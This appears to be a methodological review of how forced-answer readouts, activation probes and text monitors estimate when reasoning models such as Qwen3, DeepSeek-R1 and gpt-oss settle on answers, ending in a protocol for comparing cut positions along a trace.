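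An imperfect readout affects the rules differently. Suppose that A is available from the start, but the readout has a 5 per cent chance of recording something else at every cut except the last. If these errors are independent, then under the last-change rule the settling point averages 41 per cent of the trace with 20 cuts and 81 per cent with 100 cuts. The model and the readout are the same in both cases, but extra cuts provide more chances for a late error.

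Extra cuts have the opposite effect under the first-appearance rule. They make the date earlier, because each one is another chance for an early match. A trace of 2,000 tokens may well contain 100 sentences, so cutting after every sentence can push the dates from the two rules far apart. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a suffix that causes an error after one sentence will often cause another after the next. This dependence would weaken the effect but not reverse it.

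This is one way prompt design could matter even when it hardly changes average accuracy. If one suffix produces errors at 2 per cent of cuts and another at 5 per cent, their accuracy curves will be almost the same. But with 100 cuts, the last change of answer would come, on average, about 57 per cent of the way through the trace with the first suffix and 81 per cent with the second.

Smoothing is meant to keep such errors from determining when the model appears to settle on its answer. Datta and colleagues accept a new answer only after it has appeared at a set number of consecutive cuts. If that number is two, the series A, A, A, B, A, A becomes A throughout, so the model is counted as never having changed its answer. The series B, A, B, A, A becomes B, B, B, B, A, which moves the last change from cut 4 to cut 5. Smoothing can therefore make the model appear to settle earlier if the trace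 has a brief late change, or later if the change lasts.

### What the 32 per cent and the 760 tokens average over

Datta and colleagues report averages for Qwen3-4B across four tasks with very different results. Their detailed figures show how smoothing affects the results for each task.

| Task | Traces with at least one change: raw | Smoothed | Tokens after the last change: raw | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
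| Multiple choice | 41.4% | 33.0% | 555 | 867 |
| Numeric answers | 80.6% | 76.5% | 847 | 1,193 |
| Search queries | 46.5% | 37.0% | 148 | 107 |
| Tool selection | 2.3% | 1.2% | 647 | 856 |

Both published averages appear to come from the smoothed series, which ignores brief changes. Weighting the tasks by their number of traces gives 31 per cent with smoothing and 37 per cent without. A simple average of the token counts gives 756 with smoothing and 549 without, so smoothing accounts for about 200 of the published 760 tokens.

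The token counts leave out traces whose answer never changed. If they were included, every token in most multiple-choice traces would come after the settling point, and the published share for that task would be higher than 36 per cent of tokens without smoothing. The figure of 856 tokens for tool selection therefore describes about 12 of 1,000 traces, but the simple average gives it the same weight as the figure for numeric answers.

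The task matters far more than smoothing. On numeric mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B changed its forced answer in about four traces out of five, compared with one in 43 when it selected a tool. But Datta and colleagues also changed the readout to suit each task, so the task isn't the only difference. They reduced the multiple-choice questions to four options, which makes a forced answer more likely to match the final answer by chance.

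Restricting the comparison to mathematics removes most of the apparent conflict with Liu and Wang. In the numeric traces whose answer changed, the last unsmoothed change came after 57 per cent of the tokens for Qwen3-4B, 50 to 54 per cent for the larger Qwen3 models, and 61 per cent for gpt-oss-20b at high effort and 75 per cent at medium effort. These figures fall on both sides of Liu and Wang's 60 per cent, which was measured on different models and in sentences instead of tokens.

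Zhai and colleagues still estimate that models settle much earlier than Datta and colleagues do, even for closely related models. Zhai and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B-Thinking gave its first correct forced answer after about 9 per cent of the steps on MATH-500. Datta and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B-A3B's answer never changed in 31 per cent of numeric traces and last changed about halfway through the others. If the unchanged traces are counted as settled from the start, the answer last changed roughly 34 per cent of the way through on average.

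The difference between when the final answer first appears and when the answer last changes could account for much of this gap. In the numeric traces from Qwen3-30B-A3B, the answer changed 6.75 times on average before smoothing and 1.06 times after. With nearly seven changes in a trace, the final answer may appear and disappear several times before it stays. Zhai and colleagues also exclude wrong traces, which probably removes many problems on which the answer kept changing.

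Problem difficulty also changes the estimate within a single study. MATH-500 grades its problems by difficulty from 1 to 5. For R1-Distill-7B, the first correct forced answer came after 27 per cent of the steps at level 1 and 54 per cent at level 5. For QwQ-32B, it came after 5 and 15 per cent. Two studies using the same benchmark could therefore disagree if one sampled more hard problems or kept more of the traces that solved them.

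### Reading the activations instead of forcing an answer

Reading the same prefix with a different method tests the readout more directly, because the trace doesn't change. *Reasoning Theater* compares three such methods on DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. Each method predicts the model's final answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

| Reader | What it receives | What it may return |
|---|---|---|
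| Forced answer | The prefix, the end-of-thinking token and the opening of a data record with an empty answer field | One of four letters |
| Activation probe | The model's activations for the question and the prefix | A probability for each of four letters |
| Text monitor (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | The question, the options and the text of the prefix | One of four letters, or "N/A" |

The *activation probe* is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. It combines the activations using a learned weight for each token, then predicts an answer letter. The researchers trained one probe for each layer of the model, on prefixes of random length from MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of general-knowledge questions. They then tested the best probe on 528 other MMLU-Redux questions and 157 from GPQA Diamond. They instructed the monitor not to solve the question, and to treat a neutral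 review of the options as no evidence either way.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer predicted the final answer well from the start of the trace, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA Diamond, all three began near chance and improved more gradually. The researchers divided each trace into 20 equal parts and calculated how fast each method's accuracy rose in each part. The table gives the average difference between the monitor's rate and that of each other method, with zero meaning that both rose equally fast.

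| Model and benchmark | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The probe and the forced answer lead to the same conclusion about the two benchmarks, which is good evidence that the forcing suffix didn't create the difference between them. The probe works without a closed thinking block, a request for an answer or an answer field, so none of these can explain its early success on MMLU-Redux.

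The comparison with the monitor is harder to interpret because the monitor can abstain, and an abstention never matches the final answer, while a forced guess sometimes does. If a trace reviews all four options before naming one, a careful monitor will answer "N/A" for most of its length, even if the review is necessary. The measure also excludes any constant lead, so it would be zero if the forced answer were 20 points more accurate than the monitor at every position.

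A stricter rule for stability gives a lower estimate of how often these models settle on an answer immediately. The researchers counted traces in which the probe's confidence in its answer stayed at or above 90 per cent throughout. On MMLU-Redux, this was true of 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces (41 per cent) and 124 of 514 gpt-oss-120b traces (24 per cent). Datta and colleagues found that the forced answer never changed in 50 to 68 per cent of their multiple-choice traces, but their rule requires only that the same letter remain the top choice, however narrow its lead.

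### Where the probe and the forced answer disagree

The forced answer and the probe don't always agree, even on the large models. When they disagreed early in MMLU-Redux traces, the forced answer was right more often for DeepSeek-R1 and the probe more often for gpt-oss-120b. On GPQA Diamond, the forced answer did better for both models, but the probe had been trained only on MMLU-Redux, so it may have transferred poorly.

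The disagreement is much larger for the smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. At 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the probe predicted the final answer better throughout the trace than the forced answer did. At 14 and 32 billion, the two methods did equally well in the first half. In the second half, the probe improved while the forced answer became less accurate.

A forced answer should normally become a better guide to the final answer as the cut moves later, because more of the model's own reasoning is included. *Reasoning Theater* offers two explanations for why this might not happen. One is that closing the reasoning block abruptly puts the model in a situation it rarely meets in training. The other is that the model may answer from whatever calculation it was doing at the cut. Either would create a bias that depends on where the cut falls, and the first results directly from prompt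 design.

Choosing the best of many probes may have made the probe look somewhat better than it is, but this choice can't explain why the forced answer got worse. The answer format is a possible cause of the decline. The researchers chose the suffixes that most often led to an immediate letter, and they recorded a letter's score only if the letter was among the 20 most probable tokens. If the letters lost probability late in the trace, as they did for Qwen3-8B's boxed answers, their ranking would become less reliable there. Reporting the total probability of the valid options at each position would test this.

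For these models, the method used to read out the answer could easily change the estimated settling point. The probe's curve suggests that the final answer becomes steadily more available. A rule that places the settling point at the last change in the forced answers would pick up many late changes, including some that the suffix may have caused.

### What agreement between readers shows

When the probe and the forced answer agree, the activations contain information about the final answer, and the model can express it when given that suffix. Their agreement doesn't show that the model has decided. The best probes could predict the answer while the model was still reading the question, so part of what they detect may be the model's tendency to give certain answers to certain kinds of questions.

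The probe may also compute part of the answer itself. A linear probe on a single token averaged only 32 per cent accuracy on DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux traces, compared with 88 per cent for the probe that combined many tokens. The researchers trained a second probe of the same kind as the successful one on random labels, and its accuracy stayed near chance. They conclude that the successful probe only reads out existing information. But random labels contain no pattern that a probe could learn and apply to new questions, so this control can't show how much of the answer a probe trained on correct labels computes from the activations.

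The two readers aren't fully independent either. Both depend on activations from the same prefix, so if a misleading sentence pushes the model towards B, both may give B. Their agreement makes it less likely that the suffix produced the answer, but it doesn't rule out that the model copied the answer from the trace.

### Giving the same prefix to another model

Zhai and colleagues also had gpt-4o-mini read the traces, and unlike the Gemini monitor, it had to answer the problem. On average, it could answer correctly without the last 31 to 60 per cent of the steps, compared with 61 to 93 per cent for the models that wrote the traces. The averages are close for some models, but within a single trace, gpt-4o-mini and the model that wrote it rarely first answer correctly at the same step. The table compares their first correct answers on MATH-500.

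| Model that wrote the trace | Traces compared | Same step for both readers | Original model earlier | Average difference, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 345 | 28.4% | 48.7% | 1.9 later |
| QwQ-32B | 320 | 13.1% | 81.9% | 10.1 earlier |
| R1-Distill-7B | 102 | 10.8% | 51.0% | 0.2 later |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 48 | 0.0% | 95.8% | 28.2 earlier |

For R1-Distill-7B, the average difference is close to zero because large differences in both directions cancel out. The two readers chose the same step in only one trace out of nine. The Qwen3 result covers 48 of the model's 314 correct traces, so it may not hold for the rest.

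Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 has an affinity with the style of its own traces, which lets it extract an answer where another model can't. The instructions given to gpt-4o-mini probably matter too. It should be able to solve most GSM8K problems unaided, yet it needed about two-thirds of Qwen3's steps on them. Either its prompt restricted it to the partial reasoning or the unfinished text led it to wrong answers. In both cases, its estimate of when Qwen3 settled on an answer depends partly on how the researchers prompted it.

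Two readers can also agree simply because both copy an answer already written in the trace. When the prompt contained only the last 5 per cent of a correct QwQ-32B trace, the recorded answer was always correct, which copying alone could explain. Agreement near the end of a trace is therefore weak evidence of when the model found the solution.

### Which disagreements could come from the prompt?

The best test of two published recipes would be R1-Distill-7B on MATH-500, because Liu and Wang used that combination and so did Zhai and colleagues. Zhai and colleagues found that the first correct answer came after 39 per cent of the steps on average. Liu and Wang describe the results for all their models as similar to those for R1-Distill-32B, whose distribution peaks near 80 per cent. The gap is wide, although an average and a peak aren't directly comparable.

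Zhai and colleagues' suffix supplies an open box, whereas Liu and Wang's allows a free answer, in which R1-Distill-7B often keeps reasoning. That extra reasoning should, if anything, let the model reach its final answer from earlier cuts, yet Liu and Wang find that it settles later. The studies' different rules for when an answer counts as settled therefore explain the disagreement better than their suffixes do.

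The prompt could still contribute to the disagreement in two ways. First, if the program treats equivalent free answers as different, a switch between them counts as a late change. Second, Liu and Wang tell the model in the original question to output only a boxed answer. This may shorten the trace, and if there is less checking at the end, the model will settle on its answer later as a share of the trace's length. R1-Distill-32B's outputs on GSM8K averaged only 236 tokens.

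Garcia's figure probably reflects the models he tested more than the prompt. Most of them are ordinary chat models, and in his stepwise GSM8K test Qwen 2.5-3B got hardly any answers right, so there were few correct answers it could have settled on early. A large reasoning model can often solve such problems before it writes anything and then uses much of its trace to check the answer, so both findings can be true.

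A published estimate can vary for no obvious reason even when the model, benchmark and rule stay the same. Zhai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 could do without 69.0 per cent of its steps on MATH-500. When they repeated the measurement with four different minimum step lengths, they got 75.7 to 76.3 per cent, yet described these values as within 0.3 points of the original. The minimum step length evidently made little difference, but something else moved the result by about seven points.

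Liu and Wang, Datta and colleagues, and Zhai and colleagues each report forced answers on their own traces using their own method, and none reports rerunning those traces with another group's method. Applying every combination of two prompt suffixes and two settling rules to one stored set of R1-Distill-7B traces would give four estimates per trace of when the model settles on its answer. Comparing suffixes under the same rule would measure the effect of the prompt, and comparing rules under the same suffix would measure the effect of the definition.

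## Which choices make forced answers comparable across positions in a trace?

Forced answers from different points in a trace are comparable if changing the readout would move the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. The same suffix can affect a short prefix more than a long one, so using it at every cut isn't enough. A researcher can remove some causes of this bias by reusing the trace's exact tokens, keeping one prompt and one closure, and leaving no room for further reasoning before the answer. To detect any remaining bias, the researcher has to run a second readout on the same prefixes and check whether the gap between the two changes along the trace.

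### A test for comparability

Suppose we measure accuracy on the same prefixes with two readouts, one that lets the model continue freely after the cut and one that allows only a letter. If the difference in accuracy is the same at every position, the two accuracy curves have the same shape. If the difference changes with position, there is a position-dependent bias, and the two readouts will give different estimates of how much the reasoning helped.

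| Accuracy | At 10% of the trace | At 50% | At 90% | Gain from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free continuation | 60% | 68% | 75% | 15 points |
| Strict readout | 40% | 60% | 75% | 35 points |
| Difference, in points | 20 | 8 | 0 | −20 |

The apparent gain from reasoning is 15 or 35 points, although the traces and the cuts are identical. The free continuation does better at the first cut, perhaps because the model can still do the missing work after it. Between positions t₁ and t₂, the disagreement is

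I = [R(d, t₂) − R(d′, t₂)] − [R(d, t₁) − R(d′, t₁)]

which here is 0 − 20 = −20 points. If the strict readout had scored 45, 53 and 60 per cent, I would be zero and both curves would show a gain of 15 points.

An I of zero doesn't prove that the shape is right, because two readouts can have the same fault. For example, after the first sentence of the pencil trace, any suffix ending in an open box may lead the model to write 84. The second readout should therefore differ from the first in kind, not only in wording.

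The result also depends on whether the researcher measures accuracy in percentage points or odds. A rise from 50 to 65 per cent and a rise from 80 to 95 per cent are both 15 points, but the odds of a correct answer grow by a factor of 1.9 in the first case and 4.75 in the second. The researcher should choose the scale before looking at the curves.

Readouts have failed at both ends of the trace. Koh and colleagues inserted an end-of-thinking token, which failed most often when it cut off most of the reasoning. Ballon and colleagues applied a letter readout to Qwen3-8B, which failed mainly after complete traces, when the model was about to begin a boxed answer.

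Carlon and colleagues added an instruction about a token limit only when they requested the answer, and they measured a smaller effect. On GPQA Diamond, the instruction changed Qwen3-14B's accuracy by −2.9 points at 512 tokens (95% interval −5.9 to 0.0) and by −0.5 points at 2,048 tokens (−2.9 to +1.9). The accuracy gain between those cuts would therefore look 2.4 points larger with the instruction. However, the intervals are too wide to show that the instruction's effect differed between the cuts, and on MMLU-Pro the effect was close to zero at both.

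### Keeping the prefix and the prompt the same

In Carlon and colleagues' procedure, a program saves the ID of every token in the prompt and output when the model writes its trace. To force an answer at 512 tokens, the program joins the prompt's IDs, the first 512 reasoning IDs and the closure's IDs. It never converts the reasoning to text and back.

Rebuilding a prefix from text can change its tokens even when the cut doesn't fall inside a word. A model might write 84 as two tokens, "8" and "4", while the tokenizer would encode the same characters as one.

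Rebuilding traces from text instead of using the exact tokens probably has little effect on average scores. With exact tokens, Qwen3-14B scored 58.5 per cent at 512 tokens on 500 MMLU-Pro questions. It scored 58.7 per cent on a separate set of traces for the same questions, which Carlon and colleagues rebuilt from text. The traces differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but saving the token IDs is easy and removes the doubt.

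The next choice is the prompt that precedes the prefix when the model answers. A *source context* keeps the prompt that produced the trace, while a *common context* uses the same prompt for every trace. For Qwen3, the common context is the ordinary prompt followed by a bare closure. For gpt-oss, it is a prompt that sets medium effort, whatever effort setting produced the trace.

A researcher can force answers under the source context, which is the prompt that produced the trace, or under a common context, which is the same for every trace. Either one stays constant along a single trace, so the choice matters when comparing traces that the model wrote under different instructions. Using the source context shows what the whole system would answer, including any effect of the instruction on the answer itself. Under a common context, only the prefixes differ, so any difference in the answers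 comes from them. The earlier test of the concise instruction used this method to separate better reasoning from a better response to the request. The drawback is that the common prompt didn't produce the trace, so the model may receive very terse reasoning after a prompt that contains no instruction to be brief.

As in their other experiments, Carlon and colleagues normally keep a trace's natural answer if it ended before the cut and force an answer if it didn't. They also compare the unfinished traces separately and have the model write short answers as a check on the letter answers.

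### Finished and unfinished traces

*Survival*, S(t), is the share of traces that are still unfinished at token position t. If N(t) is the accuracy of the natural answers from finished traces and U(t) is the accuracy of the forced answers from unfinished ones, overall accuracy is

A(t) = [1 − S(t)] · N(t) + S(t) · U(t)

Carlon and colleagues call this terminal-aware accuracy. The table compares it with each group's accuracy for Qwen3-14B on the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. The accuracy of finished traces is calculated from their other figures.

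| Cut, in tokens | Traces still unfinished | Accuracy, unfinished traces | Accuracy, finished traces | Accuracy, all traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 37.4% | | 37.4% |
| 512 | 99.0% | 41.8% | 100% (2 traces) | 42.4% |
| 2,048 | 76.8% | 44.1% | 84.8% | 53.5% |
| 8,192 | 18.7% | 29.7% | 65.8% | 59.1% |
| 16,384 | 0% | | 62.6% | 62.6% |

Between 2,048 and 8,192 tokens, accuracy falls among both finished and unfinished traces but rises overall, because 115 traces moved from the unfinished group to the finished one. They were less accurate than the 46 that had already finished, so they lowered that group's average. Only the 37 longest traces remained in the unfinished group, and those were mostly wrong.

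A researcher who plotted only unfinished traces would wrongly conclude that reasoning stopped helping after 2,048 tokens and then did harm. Such a plot would be even more misleading for gpt-oss-20b on MMLU-Pro. Accuracy across all traces rises from 43.4 per cent with no reasoning to 64.1 per cent at 512 tokens and 71.1 per cent at 2,048, while accuracy among unfinished traces falls from the same starting point to 35.5 and then 24.0 per cent.

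Ballon and colleagues sorted complete traces into five groups by length and found that shorter traces were more accurate for every model on both benchmarks. They suggest that models reason for longer when they struggle. The traces that reach a late token position therefore come disproportionately from difficult questions.

To see whether the extra reasoning helped on those questions, a researcher would have to compare accuracy at different points in the same traces, for example by forcing answers from the 37 longest at 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens. The result would apply only to questions that make the model think for a long time, but a change in the questions couldn't explain any difference in accuracy.

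Terminal-aware accuracy can rise because the model reasons better or because it finishes sooner. At 512 tokens on GPQA Diamond, gpt-oss-120b was 19.0 points more accurate at low effort than at high effort. Cases where only the low-effort trace had finished contributed 15.8 of those points, and cases where neither had finished contributed 3.2. The interval for the difference among cases where neither had finished included zero. Most of the advantage therefore came from finishing early, and there is little evidence that low-effort reasoning was better at the same stage.

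Finished traces can also hide a difference between readouts. On MMLU-Pro with no added instruction, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose by 12.4 points between 512 and 2,048 tokens when Carlon and colleagues read the answer from letter probabilities, and by 11.8 points when the model wrote its answer. The two gains differ by only 0.6 points, which looks like good evidence of comparability.

The gap between the two readouts was 0.6 points at 512 tokens, when about 80 per cent of traces were unfinished, and 1.2 points at 2,048 tokens, when only 28 per cent were. If finished traces kept the same natural answers under both readouts, the unfinished ones account for the whole gap. Dividing by their share gives a gap among unfinished traces of about 0.8 points at 512 tokens and about 4 points at 2,048. Unreadable written answers are a likely cause, and the traces still unfinished at 2,048 tokens also involve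 harder questions. Either way, researchers should test comparability on unfinished traces as well as on the full set.

### When to use tokens and when to use percentages

Measuring position as a percentage of trace length keeps every completed trace in every point on the curve, so short traces do not drop out at later positions. This suits questions about how answers develop over completed traces. But each point combines traces cut off after very different amounts of reasoning. Drawing a separate curve for each range of trace lengths would show whether the average describes both long and short traces.

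Token counts are better than percentages for studying deadlines or budgets, and for comparing two instructions that affect the length of the trace. For example, the concise instruction moved the halfway point of Qwen3-14B's median MMLU-Pro trace from about 540 tokens to 340. A comparison at 50 per cent would give the concise condition about 200 fewer tokens and obscure whether it produced better answers in the same time.

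On either axis, the last point differs from the others because the model ended the trace itself, whereas the researcher cut it off at the earlier points. The last point should therefore have its own mark on the graph, and claims about the final stretch of reasoning need a comparison between the complete trace and one cut just before its natural end.

### Why agreement at the end doesn't validate early cuts

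A forced answer can be compared with the model's natural answer only when the trace is complete. Carlon and colleagues made 10,627 such comparisons, and agreement ranged from 98.3 to 100 per cent. Of the 36 disagreements, 26 came from ordinary Qwen3-14B traces on MMLU-Pro.

They also checked that the prompt didn't contain the natural answer. In a separate set of 2,788 completed gpt-oss traces, none of the prefixes contained the marker that opens the final channel.

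These results show that the readout works when the reasoning is complete, but not that it works after 10 per cent of the trace. At that point, the prefix may not name an answer yet, the model would not have ended its reasoning on its own, and the leading options may be close enough for a small effect of the suffix to reverse their order. There is also no natural answer at that point to check the forced one against.

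Failure at the end of a trace doesn't show that early readings are wrong either, since Qwen3-8B's problem with boxes was smaller at earlier cuts. The agreement test's high figures don't contradict the failure Ballon and colleagues found, because the test covered Qwen3-14B and the two gpt-oss models but not Qwen3-8B.

A scripted control can test an early cut because the researcher decides what the prefix contains. For the 96 uninformative questions described earlier, Carlon and colleagues also wrote traces that named the correct letter at the start. If cutting the traces and reading the answers worked, these traces should have had a large advantage over the ones that named the letter later when cut at 64 tokens, and none when cut at 512.

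| Cut | Letter named at the start | Letter named after token 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 100% correct | 25% correct |
| 512 tokens | 100% correct | 100% correct |

The results match the prediction. The program evidently kept the right tokens, and the readout detected a letter as soon as the prefix contained it.

But the model only had to repeat a letter. A harder control would use prefixes that give enough information for one short calculation but not its result, such as "7 boxes hold 84 pencils, and the school gives away 15". Researchers could then vary how much work remains and see when each readout begins to fail. This would test whether the readout detects an answer the model can work out, which is closer to what most studies want to measure.

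### Accuracy and probability scores can disagree

The choice of score can change the comparison even when the prefixes and the readout are the same. Carlon and colleagues found this when they compared completed low- and medium-effort gpt-oss traces with high-effort traces cut at the same length. They calculated accuracy, log loss and the Brier score from the same letter probabilities. The last two use the rescaled probability q(y) of each option y. Log loss is −ln q for the correct option, and the Brier score is

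Σ [q(y) − 1(y is correct)]²

Lower values are better for both log loss, which has no upper limit, and the Brier score, which can't exceed 2. The table shows three of the eight comparisons, with the completed trace first and the high-effort prefix second.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, GPQA Diamond, low effort | 55.9% / 41.4% | 0.878 / 0.723 | 5.73 / 1.40 |
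| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA Diamond, low effort | 65.0% / 41.4% | 0.700 / 1.014 | 8.87 / 3.35 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Pro, medium effort | 79.1% / 54.9% | 0.419 / 0.759 | 5.62 / 3.20 |

Completed traces had higher accuracy than the high-effort prefixes in all eight comparisons, but also higher log loss in all eight. They had better Brier scores in seven, although the interval for the difference included zero in two of those.

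Completed traces left the models almost certain of their answers, whether right or wrong. For gpt-oss-120b at low effort on GPQA Diamond, the wrong answers had an average log loss of 25.3, which corresponds to a probability of about one in 100 billion on the correct letter. About 35 per cent of the answers were wrong, so they contributed about 8.9 (0.35 × 25.3) to the average log loss across all answers, which is essentially the whole average.

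Completed traces had a higher average log loss than prefixes (8.9 versus 3.35) but a lower median (0.000 versus 2.144), because more than half of the completed answers were correct and nearly certain. If the researcher replaced every probability below 0.0001 with 0.0001, the completed traces' average would fall to about 3.2, slightly below the prefixes' unadjusted average. The result would then depend heavily on where the researcher set that limit.

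A model that is always certain and has accuracy a gets a Brier score of 2(1 − a), which is 0.88 at 55.9 per cent accuracy and 0.70 at 65 per cent. The reported scores are almost identical to these, so they add hardly any information about the completed traces beyond their accuracy. Spreading probability evenly over four options gives a score of 0.75, so a model that is always certain needs an accuracy above 62.5 per cent to do better. This explains why gpt-oss-20b's completed low-effort traces have a worse Brier score than the prefixes despite being more accurate.

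These comparisons are between effort settings rather than points in one trace, but the same problem could easily arise along a trace because models become nearly certain towards the end even when they are wrong. Log loss might then get worse over the final stretch while accuracy improves, so the two scores would imply different points at which reasoning stopped helping. Accuracy is the clearest main measure if the question is which answer the model would give. The Brier score, the median log loss and the share of very low probabilities can show how confidence changes.

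### A protocol for comparing positions

The table gives a protocol for comparing cuts along the same traces. Its last column shows which steps have experimental support and which rest mainly on argument.

| Step | Problem it addresses | Support |
|---|---|---|
| **Fix** the prefix by reusing saved token IDs | Accidental changes to the input | Argument; averages from rebuilt text were similar |
| Fix one prompt and one closure for every cut | Changes in the request along the trace | Argument |
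| Fix each cut at the nearest sentence end | Broken sentences | Argument |
| Fix the opening of the answer in the model's usual format | Reasoning after the cut; answers in an unexpected form | Experiments by Koh and colleagues, Ehab and colleagues, and Ballon and colleagues |
| **Vary** the readout on the same prefixes, using at least two different kinds | Bias from one method | Experiments in *Reasoning Theater* |
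| **Record** whether each trace has finished, and its natural answer | Selection of long, difficult traces | Survival figures from Carlon and colleagues |
| Record valid-option mass or the share of readable answers at each cut | Format failures | The boxed answers of Qwen3-8B |
| Record where the trace first names each candidate | Copying | Garcia's experiments, mostly on chat models |
| **Test** the readout on scripted traces | Errors in cutting or reading | The scripted control by Carlon and colleagues |
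| Test whether the gap between readouts changes with position | Position-dependent bias | Statistical argument |

For a multiple-choice benchmark, the first readout could be the letter probabilities and the second could be a short written answer. An activation probe would be a more independent check because it needs no suffix, but the researcher has to train it. Comparing the two readouts at three cuts, near the start, middle and end of the trace, is enough to detect a large change in the gap between them. If the gap is steady, the remaining cuts need only one readout.

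The final test can use one number per question. Let Yᵢ(d, t) be the share of question i's traces that give a correct answer with readout d at position t. Then

Iᵢ = [Yᵢ(d, t₂) − Yᵢ(d′, t₂)] − [Yᵢ(d, t₁) − Yᵢ(d′, t₁)]

Suppose a question has one trace. At the early cut, the free answer is right and the strict one is wrong. At the late cut, both are right, so Iᵢ is 0 − 1 = −1. The average of Iᵢ over all questions is the I defined at the start of this section.

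To calculate an interval, the researcher randomly draws questions from the original set, allowing repeats, until the new set is the same size. Each question keeps all its traces, cuts and readouts, because answers from the same question aren't independent evidence. The researcher recalculates I, repeats the process 10,000 times and takes the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results. Carlon and colleagues resample questions this way to compare prompts, and the same method works for readouts.

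If traces are cut at fixed token counts, the test should include a version restricted to traces that are unfinished at both positions. Otherwise, finished traces may hide a change in the gap, or the gap may appear to change only because the set of unfinished traces differs between cuts. If traces are cut at percentages of their length below 100, every trace can be included because none is finished at either cut.

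Two readouts may not be comparable even if the interval includes zero. If Iᵢ has a standard deviation of 0.5, the interval extends about 7 points either side with GPQA Diamond's 198 questions and about 4 points with 500. GPQA Diamond alone could therefore detect the 20-point disagreement in the invented example, but it could easily miss a 5-point disagreement. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either side would take about 2,400 questions.

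The researcher should decide beforehand how large a disagreement would matter, and call the readouts comparable only if the whole interval lies within that limit. A limit of 3 points might be reasonable if the reported gain is 30 points, but not if it is 4. If the test fails, the researcher should treat the size of the gain as dependent on the readout and report both curves rather than their average, which would describe neither.

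### When a free answer is the better choice

This protocol is meant to measure which answer is available at each cut. If the aim is to predict how a deployed system will behave, the readout should match that system, even if the model reasons further after only some cuts.

Carlon and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Qwen3-14B. They let the model reason up to a limit and then write a short answer, a two-stage procedure that Qwen's developers document. If the model reaches the limit, the program adds the sentence about limited time and closes the reasoning block. The table compares Qwen3-14B's results when no limit was announced with those from the letter readout.

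| Benchmark and readout | 512 tokens | 2,048 tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, two-stage procedure | 41.8% | 53.4% | 11.6 points |
| GPQA Diamond, letter probabilities | 42.3% | 52.5% | 10.2 points |
| MMLU-Pro, two-stage procedure | 58.7% | 71.3% | 12.6 points |
| MMLU-Pro, letter probabilities | 58.5% | 71.0% | 12.5 points |

The gains are similar, so the letter readout would have predicted this system's average accuracy well. But the answer stage stopped after 16 tokens, leaving almost no room for further reasoning. A product that allows thousands of tokens after the closure could behave very differently, especially with a model like QwQ-32B, which often resumes reasoning. A test of that product therefore has to use the product's token limit.
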